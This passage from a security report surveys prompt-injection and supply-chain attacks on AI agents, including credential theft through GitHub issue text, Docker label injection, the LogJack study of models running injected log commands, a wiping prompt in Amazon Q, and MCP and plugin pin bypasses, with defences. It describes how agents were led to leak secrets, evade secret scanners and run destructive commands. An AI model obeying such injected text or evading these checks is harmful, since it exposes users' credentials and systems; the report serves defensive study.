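In Cline's case, the attacker needed the cache because the valuable secrets were in another job, but often they are in the same job as the agent. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, which describes attacks on three agents that run in GitHub Actions. Guan found the first attack and confirmed the pattern in the other two agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In each attack, the attacker writes something on GitHub, and the agent reads it and collects credentials from its runner. The credentials also appear on GitHub, so the attacker doesn't need a server to receive them.

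| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the injected text is | Title of a pull request | Title of an issue and comments on it | Hidden comment in an issue |
| What starts the agent | The pull request | The issue or comment | A maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot |
| Where the credentials appear | A review comment or the job's log | A public comment | A file in a new pull request |
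| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork, so an outsider could use the first attack only against repositories whose owners had changed that default. Guan says such repositories exist but doesn't say how many. The restriction doesn't apply to workflows triggered by issues, and Cline's triage job had its API key no matter who opened the issue.

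Copilot was the best defended. GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell, scanned its changes for secrets before they left the runner, and blocked connections to most outside addresses. Guan got past all three defenses. Other processes on the same machine still had the credentials, simple encoding hid them from the scanner, and the agent sent them out by pushing a commit to GitHub, which it has to be able to do. Having a person start the agent gave little protection, because GitHub doesn't display hidden comments and the maintainer who assigned the issue saw only a harmless request.

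All three companies accepted the reports, but none removed the underlying problem. Anthropic rated its flaw as critical and blocked the command Guan had used to list credentials, but Guan points out that another common command does the same thing. Anthropic also added warnings to the documentation and stated that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added protective wording to the system prompt but left the agent with the same tools. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. After Guan sent more evidence, it called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was exploring ways to restrict it.

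Anthropic's position is defensible in one respect. If no model can be guaranteed to resist injection, it is honest to tell users not to run the tool on strangers' pull requests. But users have to hear that warning, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the companies published an advisory or registered a CVE number. Many people pin a workflow to one version and forget about it, and they would normally learn from an advisory that they need to update.

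Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent needs and blocking everything else, an application of least privilege. For workflow files, Microsoft suggests that an agent shouldn't combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Each of the three agents in Guan's tests combined all of these, as did Cline's. The rule is useful because someone can check it by reading the file, without estimating how easily the model can be fooled. The check also has to cover anything the job shares with other jobs, such as the cache.

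### Malicious workflows and workflows that admit outside text

Cline's maintainers wrote the workflow file themselves, in good faith, and nobody tampered with it. It did what they intended until a stranger supplied the title. A malicious workflow file is a different problem, because the attacker writes the instructions that the runner follows. *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, from the security company Upwind, describes a campaign that involved both problems. An automated attacker sent pull requests to projects whose legitimate workflows ran outsiders' code with the project's own privileges. It stole access tokens this way and then used them to alter workflow files, among other things.

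To plant a malicious workflow, an attacker needs write access, a stolen token or a careless maintainer who merges the change. The change appears in the repository's history, so reviewers have a chance to catch it and the owners can remove it afterwards. To exploit a legitimate workflow that accepts outside text, however, an attacker may need only a GitHub account. The attack doesn't change the workflow file, so there is nothing for reviewers of later changes to catch. The owners have to redesign the job, because restoring an earlier version doesn't help unless it predates the workflow.

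Attackers can also search for such workflows in bulk, because workflow files in public repositories are visible to everyone. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises the security company Radware's findings on at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments with hidden commands, posted to 61 repositories. Most appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The commands worked only where a workflow pasted the text straight into shell code, and Radware found evidence of this in two cases. No AI agent was involved. A workflow that pastes text into a shell is fairly easy to find with a scanner, and its owner can fix it by passing the text as data. That fix isn't available for a workflow that passes the text to an agent with a shell, because the model processes the text as language either way.

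Attackers can also use an agent in a legitimate workflow to propose malicious changes. Microsoft found a prompt injection disguised as a feature request in an issue on a fork of a large documentation project. It got the project's triage bot to add hidden code to a page and open a pull request with the change. If someone had merged it, the page would have sent visitors' login sessions to the attacker. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test what worked. The attacker had no write access, and a maintainer of the real project would have seen a pull request from the project's own bot.

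## Infrastructure definitions, container labels and cloud roles

Some pipelines create servers, databases and access rights rather than publishing software as Cline's did. Some companies now let agents help with this work, for example by diagnosing and repairing crashed services.

An agent may follow injected text in an infrastructure file or in the related labels, descriptions and logs. Separately, someone may change the file to give the agent's cloud account more permissions. Like a changed setting, a wider cloud role takes effect whether or not the model follows any injected text, and it makes any later injection or mistake more damaging.

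### DockerDash

Docker packages a program and everything it needs into an image, which other people can download and run as a container. An image can have labels, short notes giving details such as its version and maintainer. Docker doesn't execute these labels, but its AI assistant, Ask Gordon, read them when a user asked about an image. Noma Labs found that Ask Gordon would also follow instructions in them, and named the flaw DockerDash. Noma sells a platform for securing AI tools, according to Cloud Native Now's *Noma Security Identifies Security Flaw in Docker AI Assistant*.

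The Hacker News (2026) describes the attack in these steps:

1. The attacker publishes an image with an instruction in one of its labels.
2. A user asks Ask Gordon about the image.
3. Ask Gordon reads the labels, treats the instruction as part of its task and requests a tool.
4. The request goes to the MCP gateway, a program that passes requests from agents to MCP servers. The gateway assumes that the user wanted it.
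5. The tool carries out the request with the user's Docker privileges.

In the command-line version and in cloud systems, the attacker could run commands this way, and on many Linux machines anyone who controls Docker can take control of the whole computer. The desktop version gave Ask Gordon read-only access, so the same technique could only steal data there, according to SecurityWeek's *DockerDash Flaw in Docker AI Assistant Leads to RCE, Data Theft*. Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon* lists container configurations, network settings and environment variables among the data that could be stolen. Developers often keep passwords and access tokens in environment variables.

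By the time the gateway received anything, the model had already turned the label into an ordinary tool request, which looked the same as one the user had wanted. The gateway therefore had little chance of distinguishing a descriptive label from an authorised instruction, though Noma blames it for failing to do so.

Noma reported the flaw on 17 September 2025. Docker confirmed it on 13 October and fixed it in Docker Desktop 4.50.0 on 6 November, and Noma published its findings in February 2026. According to Docker's release notes, Ask Gordon no longer displays images from web addresses that users provide, and it asks for confirmation before running any MCP tool. The image change closes one way of getting data out. An attacker could make the assistant put stolen data in an image's address, and Docker Desktop would send the data when it fetched the image.

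The release notes list both changes under bug fixes and enhancements, with no mention of a vulnerability, and Docker's list of security announcements has no entry for version 4.50.0. A company would therefore have had little reason to update quickly until Noma published its findings.

The same release fixed a second flaw, which Cohen (2025) described for Pillar Security in *Ask Gordon, Meet the Attacker*. Cohen put a short pointer in the description of a repository on Docker Hub, Docker's public catalogue of images. When a user asked Ask Gordon to describe the repository, it fetched further instructions from the attacker's server, then sent the attacker the chat history and details of the user's builds. Docker issued no CVE number because Ask Gordon was still in beta.

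A list of permitted domains would have blocked the two requests to outside servers that the demonstration needed. Cohen argues that such a list wouldn't have helped, because the injected text was on Docker's own site, but that only explains why the list wouldn't have stopped Ask Gordon from reading the description.

### Instructions in cloud logs

Getting text into a company's logs is much easier than using a container label, which requires an attacker to publish an image and wait for somebody to ask about it. Programs often record the input that caused an error, so a stranger can put an instruction in the log by typing it into a web form. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that cloud providers also record file names, request parameters and browser identification strings exactly as the client sent them.

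*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested how agents respond to injected commands. Shah, who works at Amazon but did the study independently, stored 42 texts, such as application logs, error reports and build output, in real AWS (Amazon Web Services) resources. Of these, 32 contained an injected command and 10 were harmless. Some injections crudely claimed to override the system, while others looked like normal repair advice and cited an invented company procedure.

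Shah gave eight models tools for reading this material and running commands, and tried every text five times under each of three system prompts. The "active" prompt told the model it could investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added that the model should report its findings and not carry out any fixes. The "encouraged" prompt told it to carry out fixes directly. The test program intercepted every command, so none of them ran.

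The strictest measure counted a run only if the first dangerous command matched the injected one exactly. A looser one counted any dangerous command.

| Model | Injected command, active prompt | Injected command, passive prompt | Any dangerous command, active prompt | Any dangerous command, harmless text, active prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
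| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The last column is important for interpreting the others. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of runs with harmless logs, partly because it would run almost any command it read, and some of those logs described repairs already completed. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often with harmless logs than with malicious ones, so the 15.6% figure is weak evidence of how well it resists injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran an injected command, but it chose dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of runs with malicious logs and in none with harmless ones. The injected text probably affected its diagnosis even though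 it didn't obey the text.

The wording of the injection made a large difference. GPT-4o did not follow a crude injection in any of five attempts, but followed one that cited a company procedure in all five. The command in the second injection would have attached a broad set of permissions to a production role. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified a command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and ran the rest.

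Six of the texts were meant to make the agent download and run a program or otherwise give the attacker control of the machine. Under the active prompt, six of the eight models carried out the instructions in at least some of these texts. The other two, both Claude models, never did so under any prompt.

The passive prompt worked very well for most models, but it isn't much use to a team that wants its agent to make repairs. It also leaves the agent able to run commands, as Llama's 30% shows.

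Shah also ran the texts through prompt injection detectors. Microsoft's detector and an open-source classifier each caught 1 of the 32 attacks, and Google's caught none. Amazon's doesn't inspect tool results. The detectors caught the same injections when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format. Google responded to Shah's report by saying that such bypasses were outside the scope of its reward programme. Shah reports no fix from Google or Microsoft.

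The exact percentages deserve some caution. Shah calculated the confidence intervals as if the 160 runs per model were independent, but those runs used only 32 texts, and GPT-4o's results suggest that repeating a text adds little information. Shah also wrote all the texts, classified commands by pattern matching without validating the method, and didn't test any commercial debugging agent. Several of the models were already old when the tests took place in April 2026.

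Real products have had the same weakness, though. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes how text in a customer's logs could get Google's cloud assistant to show the user a convincing phishing link. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could put that text in the logs by sending the customer a specially crafted request. Tenable, which sells security products, rated the flaw as medium, and Google patched it in 2025.

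A flaw in an MCP server for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, had worse consequences. An advisory on GitLab describes a test in which text in an application's logs caused an agent using Claude Haiku to send a Kubernetes request to the attacker's address. The request included the operator's access token, which the attacker could use to act on the real system with all the operator's rights. The researchers confirmed the attack on a live test cluster. The advisory links to version 3.7.0 of the server, which presumably contains the fix.

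*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports more encouraging results from earlier research. Attackers' requests left misleading entries in monitoring data, and operations agents that read the entries compromised their own clusters. Cleaning that accounted for the data's structure blocked these attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. Log filtering may therefore be more promising than Shah's results suggest, if the filter is built for the specific type of log.

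### The Amazon Q release

In July 2025, someone put a destructive prompt into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs as a VS Code extension. The prompt contained instructions for an agent to return the system to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources, as 404 Media first reported in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The cloud targets were storage buckets, virtual machines and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

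AWS (2025) explains that the attacker got in through its build service, CodeBuild, which held a token for the extension's GitHub repository. The attacker used a pull request to run code during the build and read the token from the machine's memory. The token had more permissions than it needed, so the attacker could use it to commit the prompt to the repository. Amazon's release process then included the prompt in version 1.84.0. TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security* says that this version was available from 17 to 19 July.

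According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the malicious code reached users but failed to run because of a syntax error, and it changed no services or customer environments. Amazon revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version, 1.85.0. It advised everyone to remove 1.84.0 because existing installations still contained the code.

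In a surviving copy of the first bulletin, dated 23 July, AWS wrote only that someone had attempted an unapproved modification and that it hadn't affected end users. In the 25 July update, AWS acknowledged that Amazon had distributed the code.

According to TechTarget, a person who claimed to be the attacker gave a different reason for the failure, saying they had disabled the prompt on purpose and wanted to expose Amazon's poor security. In both accounts, the prompt didn't run. Michael Bargury, who later reconstructed the Cline theft, told The Stack that the pull requests used to steal the token were still missing from the public evidence, so outsiders can't check the full account.

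The attacker could already change the extension's code and didn't need a model to do damage, so this near miss wasn't specific to prompt injection. Matt Moore of Chainguard, which sells supply chain security, told TechTarget that AI was the bait and that the real problem was unmanaged credentials and weak isolation. The prompt was still somewhat convenient for the attacker, because a conventional program would need instructions for finding each user's cloud resources, while an agent could look for them itself, using whatever access the developer had. How much it could have deleted depended mostly on that access.

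AWS has since added protection to CodeBuild against reading tokens from memory, but it still advises customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a similar CodeBuild weakness that Wiz later found in other AWS repositories.

### Terraform modules, Helm charts and annotations

No public report appears to document a real attack, or even a complete demonstration, in which an agent followed text injected through a Terraform module, provider, plan output, Helm chart or Kubernetes annotation. A provider is a plugin that Terraform uses to manage a particular service, a Helm chart is a package of Kubernetes configuration, and an annotation is a free-form note on a Kubernetes object.

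Controlplane Labs' *Someone Else Found the Hole* describes a hypothetical public Terraform module whose description gets an agent to misuse a text-processing command that it is already allowed to run without asking. Snyk's *infrastructure-as-code* (2026), an automated audit of a skill for coding agents, rates the skill medium risk because its examples use community modules from public registries. An attacker could also write an annotation claiming that the security team has already approved a dangerous setting, to get an agent reviewing the file to leave the setting out of its report.

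These attacks are plausible because the agent reads the text the same way it reads a container label. Attackers may simply have easier options. A malicious provider is a program that runs on the user's machine, and a malicious module can create whatever resources its author wants, so someone who controls either can often do harm without using a model. OpenAI made much the same argument about the malicious library in NVIDIA's test. The argument is less convincing for annotations and resource names, which don't run anything on their own.

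In the closest documented cases, the injected text is in monitoring data rather than in an infrastructure file, and the agent responds by writing or applying a harmful one. Straiker, which sells security for agents, fed an operations agent false monitoring data about an outage. The data included three invented measurements that supported the diagnosis and a repair plan whose first step was to apply a Kubernetes file.

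A flaw in k8sGPT, an open-source tool that diagnoses and repairs Kubernetes clusters, made this kind of attack easier. According to GitLab's *k8sGPT has Prompt Injection through its k8sGPT-Operator*, the automatic repair feature turned the model's output into a new configuration without checking it against the original. A repair for a memory problem could also change something else. CraftedSignal's *k8sGPT Operator Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* (April 2026) lists all versions before 0.4.32 as affected.

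### What a wider cloud role allows

In Shah's study, the agent's commands never reached AWS, so the results show only what the models tried to do. What a real cloud account would have allowed depends on the agent's role. Cloud Native Now's *Prompt Injection in Cloud-Native AI Is Now an Access Control Problem* argues that better prompts and filters are no longer adequate once a model can control infrastructure.

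Suppose the parcel company's agent investigates missing deliveries. It uses a cloud role that can read files in one storage bucket, which contains photographs of delivered parcels, and the team lets it run the cloud provider's command-line program without asking. Someone then changes two lines in main.tf:

```hcl
# Before
Action   = "s3:GetObject"
Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::delivery-photos/*"

# After
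Action   = "*"
Resource = "*"
```

An asterisk on its own means "everything", so once somebody applies the file, the role allows all actions on all resources in the company's cloud account.

| Action the agent can take without asking | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read a delivery photograph | Yes | Yes |
| Read the backups of the customer database | No | Yes |
| Delete the customer database | No | Yes |
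| Create an administrator account | No | Yes |
| Switch off the log of cloud activity | No | Yes |

A company-wide rule that explicitly denies one of these actions would still block it. Without such a rule, the agent is now authorised to run the whole account rather than just read one bucket, even though its permission to run the command-line program in .claude/settings.json hasn't changed.

The change doesn't harm anything by itself. But if the agent then reads an injected log entry containing an instruction to copy the database backups, the copy command will succeed where it would previously have failed. Reverting the two lines may not be enough, because any administrator account the agent created in the meantime would still exist.

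An attacker might hide the change in a large pull request, or use injected text to get another agent to propose it. A developer may also make it without malicious intent, granting everything to get past repeated "access denied" errors and then forgetting to narrow the role later. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) cites earlier research that lists overly permissive policies among the recurring security flaws in infrastructure code.

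### Checking the planned change

Terraform can show what it is going to do before it does it. The plan command compares the files with the existing infrastructure and produces a list of proposed changes, which Terraform can also export in a form that other programs can read. A policy tool, such as Open Policy Agent, can then test the list against the company's rules. For the parcel company, a simple rule could look like this:

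```text
For each access policy that the plan creates or changes:
    if it allows the action "*" or the resource "*":
        fail the check
```

The build pipeline would run the plan, find both asterisks in the new policy and stop before the apply step, so the agent's role would stay as it was. The result is the same whether the change came from an attacker, an agent or a developer's mistake, and no comment or description in the pull request can alter it. The pipeline also has to apply the exact plan it checked, because the files could change before it makes a new one.

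This rule would catch the example, but other changes could give the agent nearly as much power:

| Change | Would the rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| The role gets all storage actions on a named list of buckets, written as "s3:*" | No, because the rule looks for an asterisk on its own |
| Terraform attaches the provider's ready-made administrator policy | No, because the plan contains the policy's name and not its contents |
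| The role gets permission to edit its own access policy | No, but the agent can then grant itself everything else |
| Someone widens the role directly through the cloud provider's website | No, because Terraform makes no plan |

The company could add rules for the first three. A stricter approach is to have a person review any change to the agent's role, which is practical if the role rarely changes. Some values are also unknown until Terraform creates the resources they depend on, so a cautious check should reject a policy it can't read.

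More rules wouldn't help with changes made outside Terraform. The injected command that GPT-4o ran in all five attempts would have made such a change, altering a role directly through the cloud provider's command-line program. Engineers call the resulting mismatch between the code and the live cloud "drift", and *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) is about correcting it. The next Terraform plan may reveal an edit to a policy that Terraform manages, but it will usually miss an extra policy that someone attached by hand. To find that policy, the company has to inspect the permissions in the live account.

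The check also needs protection. If its rules are in the same repository as main.tf, one pull request can widen the role and delete the rule against doing so. Because Terraform starts its providers to make the plan, a malicious provider can run code, with whatever credentials the pipeline gave it, before the policy tool has a plan to check.

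## Servers and plugins that change after approval

An MCP server or plugin can change after people approve it, just as a Terraform file can change between the policy check and the apply step. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a publisher exploits this by offering something harmless, waiting for people to approve it, and then changing it.

If the parcel company's server for calculating parcel volumes runs on its publisher's machines, the publisher can return a poisoned description the next time Claude Code fetches the list of tools. Red Hat (2026) points out that such a change needs no commit, goes through no review and doesn't trigger the build pipeline. If the server is a package on the developer's computer, an update can replace its code. And if the agent program identifies the server only by a label such as "volume", someone can keep the label and change the command it refers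 to.

In each case, the developer gets a new approval prompt only if the agent program compares what it is about to use with what the developer approved.

### An approval tied to a name

Until July 2025, Cursor did not make this comparison for the commands that start MCP servers. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, written for Check Point, describe an attack in four steps:

1. The attacker adds a server to the list in a shared repository, with a harmless command that just prints a word.
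2. A developer opens the project in Cursor and approves the server.
3. The attacker changes the command but keeps the server's name.
4. The developer downloads the change or reopens the project, and Cursor runs the new command without asking.

Cursor had recorded only that the developer trusted a server with that name. In the demonstration, the second command gave the researchers control of the developer's machine, and Cursor ran it again whenever the developer opened the project. An attacker would normally need write access to the repository, but editing the file on the developer's computer also works, according to Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025). Another agent with access to the folder could therefore make the change.

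The flaw affected Cursor versions up to 1.2.4, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136*. Check Point reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the fix, but Charikov and colleagues tested it and found that any change to a server's entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. According to Tenable, nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

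This is a good fix, because the approval now applies to the text of the entry. It still doesn't cover changes to a package that the command downloads.

### An email server that copied the mail

The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. In 2025, after a series of harmless releases, its publisher added code that sent a hidden copy of each message to an outside address. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, concludes that a package's clean history doesn't guarantee that later releases will be safe.

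The postmark-mcp attack needed no prompt injection. The model wrote a correct call to the email tool, and the server made the copy after receiving the call. An approval prompt would have shown the right recipient and message, and even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented the copy. In Invariant Labs' email demonstration, by contrast, the attacker's address was in the call, where a careful user could have seen it.

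A developer who had pinned the package to one of the harmless releases would have kept the harmless code. The package is no longer on npm, but that doesn't remove it from computers that already have it.

Pinning also means that somebody has to decide whether to accept each update. Bishop Fox recommends that organisations review community packages before adopting them and again before moving the pin. Docker does this for its public catalogue of MCP servers. It pins each server to a commit, and each proposed update arrives as a separate pull request. Claude Code and Codex examine the incoming code and label anything risky, and a person makes the final decision. Docker acknowledges that agents reading untrusted code can't be fully trusted, since the code may contain injected text.

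### Plugin4Shell

A pin is only useful if the program installs what the pin specifies. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all failed to check that what they installed matched the pin.

Plugins are add-ons that can contain skills, hooks and MCP servers. Agents install them from marketplaces, which are catalogues that state where to fetch each plugin. To stop a plugin from changing after review, a marketplace can pin it to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of a repository. The attack got around the pin as follows:

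1. The attacker gains control of the plugin's repository, for example by stealing a maintainer's account.
2. The attacker creates a branch (a separate line of development) that contains malicious code, gives it the pinned hash as its name and makes it the repository's default branch.
3. The agent program asks Git for the pinned hash. Git finds both a commit and a branch that match, and chooses the branch.
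4. The agent program installs the malicious code and reports that it has installed the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but then selected it through a temporary label that a branch of the same name could override. Neither version of the attack requires a malicious marketplace. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that looks up the commit actually in the folder and stops if it doesn't match the pin.

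The victim doesn't have to do anything at the time of the attack. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*), so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin months after somebody installed it.

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compares AIR's account with the vendors' own pages as of 27 September.

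| Agent | Affected versions | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before 2.1.179 | Anthropic released the fix on 16 June and confirmed it to AIR the next day |
| Codex | Before 0.146.0 | OpenAI fixed it, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fixed version reported | No fix found in the release notes by 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | All versions | Google told AIR on 4 August that it is retiring the program and won't fix it |

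OpenAI's list of changes includes the new check, but Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.179 don't mention it. Digital Matters found no CVE number and no advisory from any of the four vendors. A company that relies on release notes to decide when to update Claude Code would have had no sign that this release was urgent.

AIR, which sells a plugin marketplace and a filter for companies, says that customers using them were not affected. It also says that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, but the number that an attacker could have reached through an installed plugin may be far smaller. According to the same post, GitHub doesn't accept branch names that look like commit hashes, so against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack works only for plugins stored on another host. AIR doesn't say how many plugins that is.

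Gaining control of a plugin's repository seems quite feasible. AIR reports that its earlier research found repository takeovers had compromised 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents.

Since June 2026, GitHub (2026) has let companies restrict Copilot to marketplaces they name, which is a partial alternative to a fix. The feature was in public preview when it was announced. The restriction keeps out dubious catalogues, but a reputable catalogue can still list a plugin whose repository an attacker now controls. A company could go further and allow only marketplaces whose plugins are all on GitHub.

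### Pinned servers with changing dependencies

James Lagermann, a director at the network security monitoring vendor Corelight, found in tests that even a working pin may cover only a small part of what runs. Zorz (2026) reports the tests in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*.

Lagermann examined MCP servers on an administrator's workstation in Corelight's lab. The configuration fixed each server to an exact release or commit. Over five weeks, although nobody changed the configuration, one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages it needs to work). Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the encryption package and the MCP development kit.

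The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads a Python package and starts it. One community server's project had published a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every package the server needs. uvx did not use the lockfile. Each time it rebuilt the server's environment, it selected versions from the public registry again, based on the package's looser requirements. The agent started one server 162 times in a week, and most starts reused an existing environment. Even so, the workstation had stored 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

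Each new build could have installed a malicious package, though Zorz doesn't report that any of the changed packages was malicious. Hijacked releases are often online for only minutes or hours, so one workstation that rebuilds every two days would probably miss most of them. Across thousands of workstations, some would rebuild while a hijacked release was online. The consequences could be serious on a machine like this one. Its servers made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and a malicious dependency would have had the same access.

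Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every start, or at every installation or build. The sample isn't random, but many users would look for a server in these catalogues, so the problem is unlikely to be rare. Lagermann reported the problem to the servers' maintainers or distributors. One company that runs an agent exchange changed its review process, and another vendor is repackaging its server.

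The researchers then tried to freeze five servers completely. They pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a lockfile with hashes, started it without the launcher and turned off its update checks. Over the next two weeks, the five servers started 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the list from the first day. Two weeks was long enough for changes to show up at the earlier rate of one build every two days.

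### What each control guarantees

Suppose the parcel company wants its volume server to stay as it was when a developer reviewed it. It could add these controls one at a time:

1. **A version number** selects one release by name. How much this guarantees depends on who controls the name. npm doesn't let a publisher reuse a version number for different code, but the owner of a Git repository can move a version tag to another commit. A range of versions guarantees less still. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* notes that attackers have published malicious code as small patch releases, which even a narrow range accepts. Stacklok sells software for running MCP servers.
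2. **A content hash** is a short string calculated from the files themselves, so any change to the files produces a different string. It guarantees that the company gets exactly the files it reviewed, provided that the installing program calculates the hash and compares it. It doesn't apply to anything those files download later.
3. **A complete lockfile** extends the same guarantee to every dependency, including the dependencies of dependencies. The installer has to use it, and the server must not fetch more code while running.
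4. **A publisher's signature** is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It guarantees that the key's holder signed these exact files, and it remains valid for new versions that the company has never reviewed.
5. **A hash of the tool definitions** covers the text that the model will read. The agent program calculates it when the developer approves the server and again whenever it fetches the definitions. If the two differ, the program holds the new text back from the model and asks for fresh approval. The hash has to include the parameter descriptions and annotations as well as the main description, because injected text can be in any of them.

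Each control stops different changes:

| Later change | Version number | Content hash | Complete lockfile | Signature | Hash of tool definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases a harmful new version, as with postmark-mcp | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | No | Only if the definitions change |
| A thief publishes a new version with a stolen token, as with Cline | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it, if the thief lacks the signing key | Only if the definitions change |
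| The owner moves a version tag to different code | No | Stops it | Stops it | No | Only if the definitions change |
| A dependency changes, as in Corelight's tests | No | No | Stops it | No | Only if the definitions change |
| A remote server returns a new description | No | No | No | No | Stops it |
| A remote server behaves differently under the same description | No | No | No | No | No |

When a server runs on the developer's own machine, a complete lockfile provides most of the protection against changes after approval, but it does nothing for a remote server because the company has no files to lock.

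A signature stops only one of these changes, but it shows whether a new version really comes from the publisher, which the other controls do not. OWASP's *MCP04:2025*, guidance from a security non-profit, recommends requiring signed statements from suppliers and watching for unexpected changes in package hashes and tool schemas. But a signature does not show whether the publisher means well. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed the harmful release, and the signature would have passed every check.

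### Signed and versioned tool definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) in 2025 as an extension to MCP. It combines the last two controls, the signature and the fresh approval, and adds a list of permissions. For the volume server, it would work like this:

1. The publisher gives the tool's definition a version number, states which permissions the tool needs and signs the whole definition.
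2. The agent program checks the signature against the publisher's public key. It then shows the developer who published the tool and what access it requests.
3. If the developer approves, the program stores a record of that exact version.
4. At each later connection, the program compares the definition with the record. The publisher may not alter an existing version, so any change requires a new version number and a new signature, and the program asks the developer again.

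ETDI helps in two situations where a plain hash gives little help. One is an impostor server that offers a tool with the same name and description as a trusted one. The impostor's definition could have the same hash as the real one, but the impostor couldn't produce the publisher's signature. The other is an update that requests more access. A hash shows only that something has changed, whereas an ETDI client could show the developer that the volume calculator now requests permission to read the customer database, which is much easier to judge than a reworded description.

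An agent program or a separate tool can use a plain hash without any help from publishers. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *MCP Supply Chain Security* describes the consultancy's own program, mcp-warden, which records the tools that a server declares and fails the build if they later change. ETDI, by contrast, requires publishers to sign their definitions and agent programs to check the signatures, so neither side gains much by starting alone. Somebody also has to tell the agent program which key belongs to which publisher. If a stranger can register a key under a name resembling a well-known company's, the signature will be valid but the developer will still be misled.

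In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) sort attacks on MCP by the earliest component that could stop them and compare the result with existing defences. They find that most defences concentrate on the tools, with gaps in the agent program, the network connection and the supply chain. They consider the agent program particularly well placed to run such checks because it has access to the tool's schema and the model's proposed action, and can still block that action. The agent program must also hold the record of the developer's approval, since a server that kept its own record could change its tools and the record together.

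Most changes that trigger a request for fresh approval are innocent. A publisher corrects a spelling mistake, or a server offers different tools because the user has logged in with another account, which the MCP specification allows. A developer who sees such prompts every week will probably start accepting them without reading. Cursor requires approval even for an added space, which is safe but makes this problem worse. Showing only the changed words would make the prompts quicker to read, and a new sentence about private keys in the description of a volume calculator would then be easy to notice.

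### The cost of staying on an old version

Freezing a server also keeps its existing faults in place. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have installed that day, and some of those packages were important for security.

Developers of MCP servers regularly fix serious flaws. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes one in the reference Git server, which can restrict an agent to a single repository. Until release 2026.10.28, a specially placed file let the server reach beyond that repository. A team that remains pinned to an earlier release still has the flaw. Removing the pin doesn't guarantee the fix, because a launcher may keep reusing an environment it built before the release.

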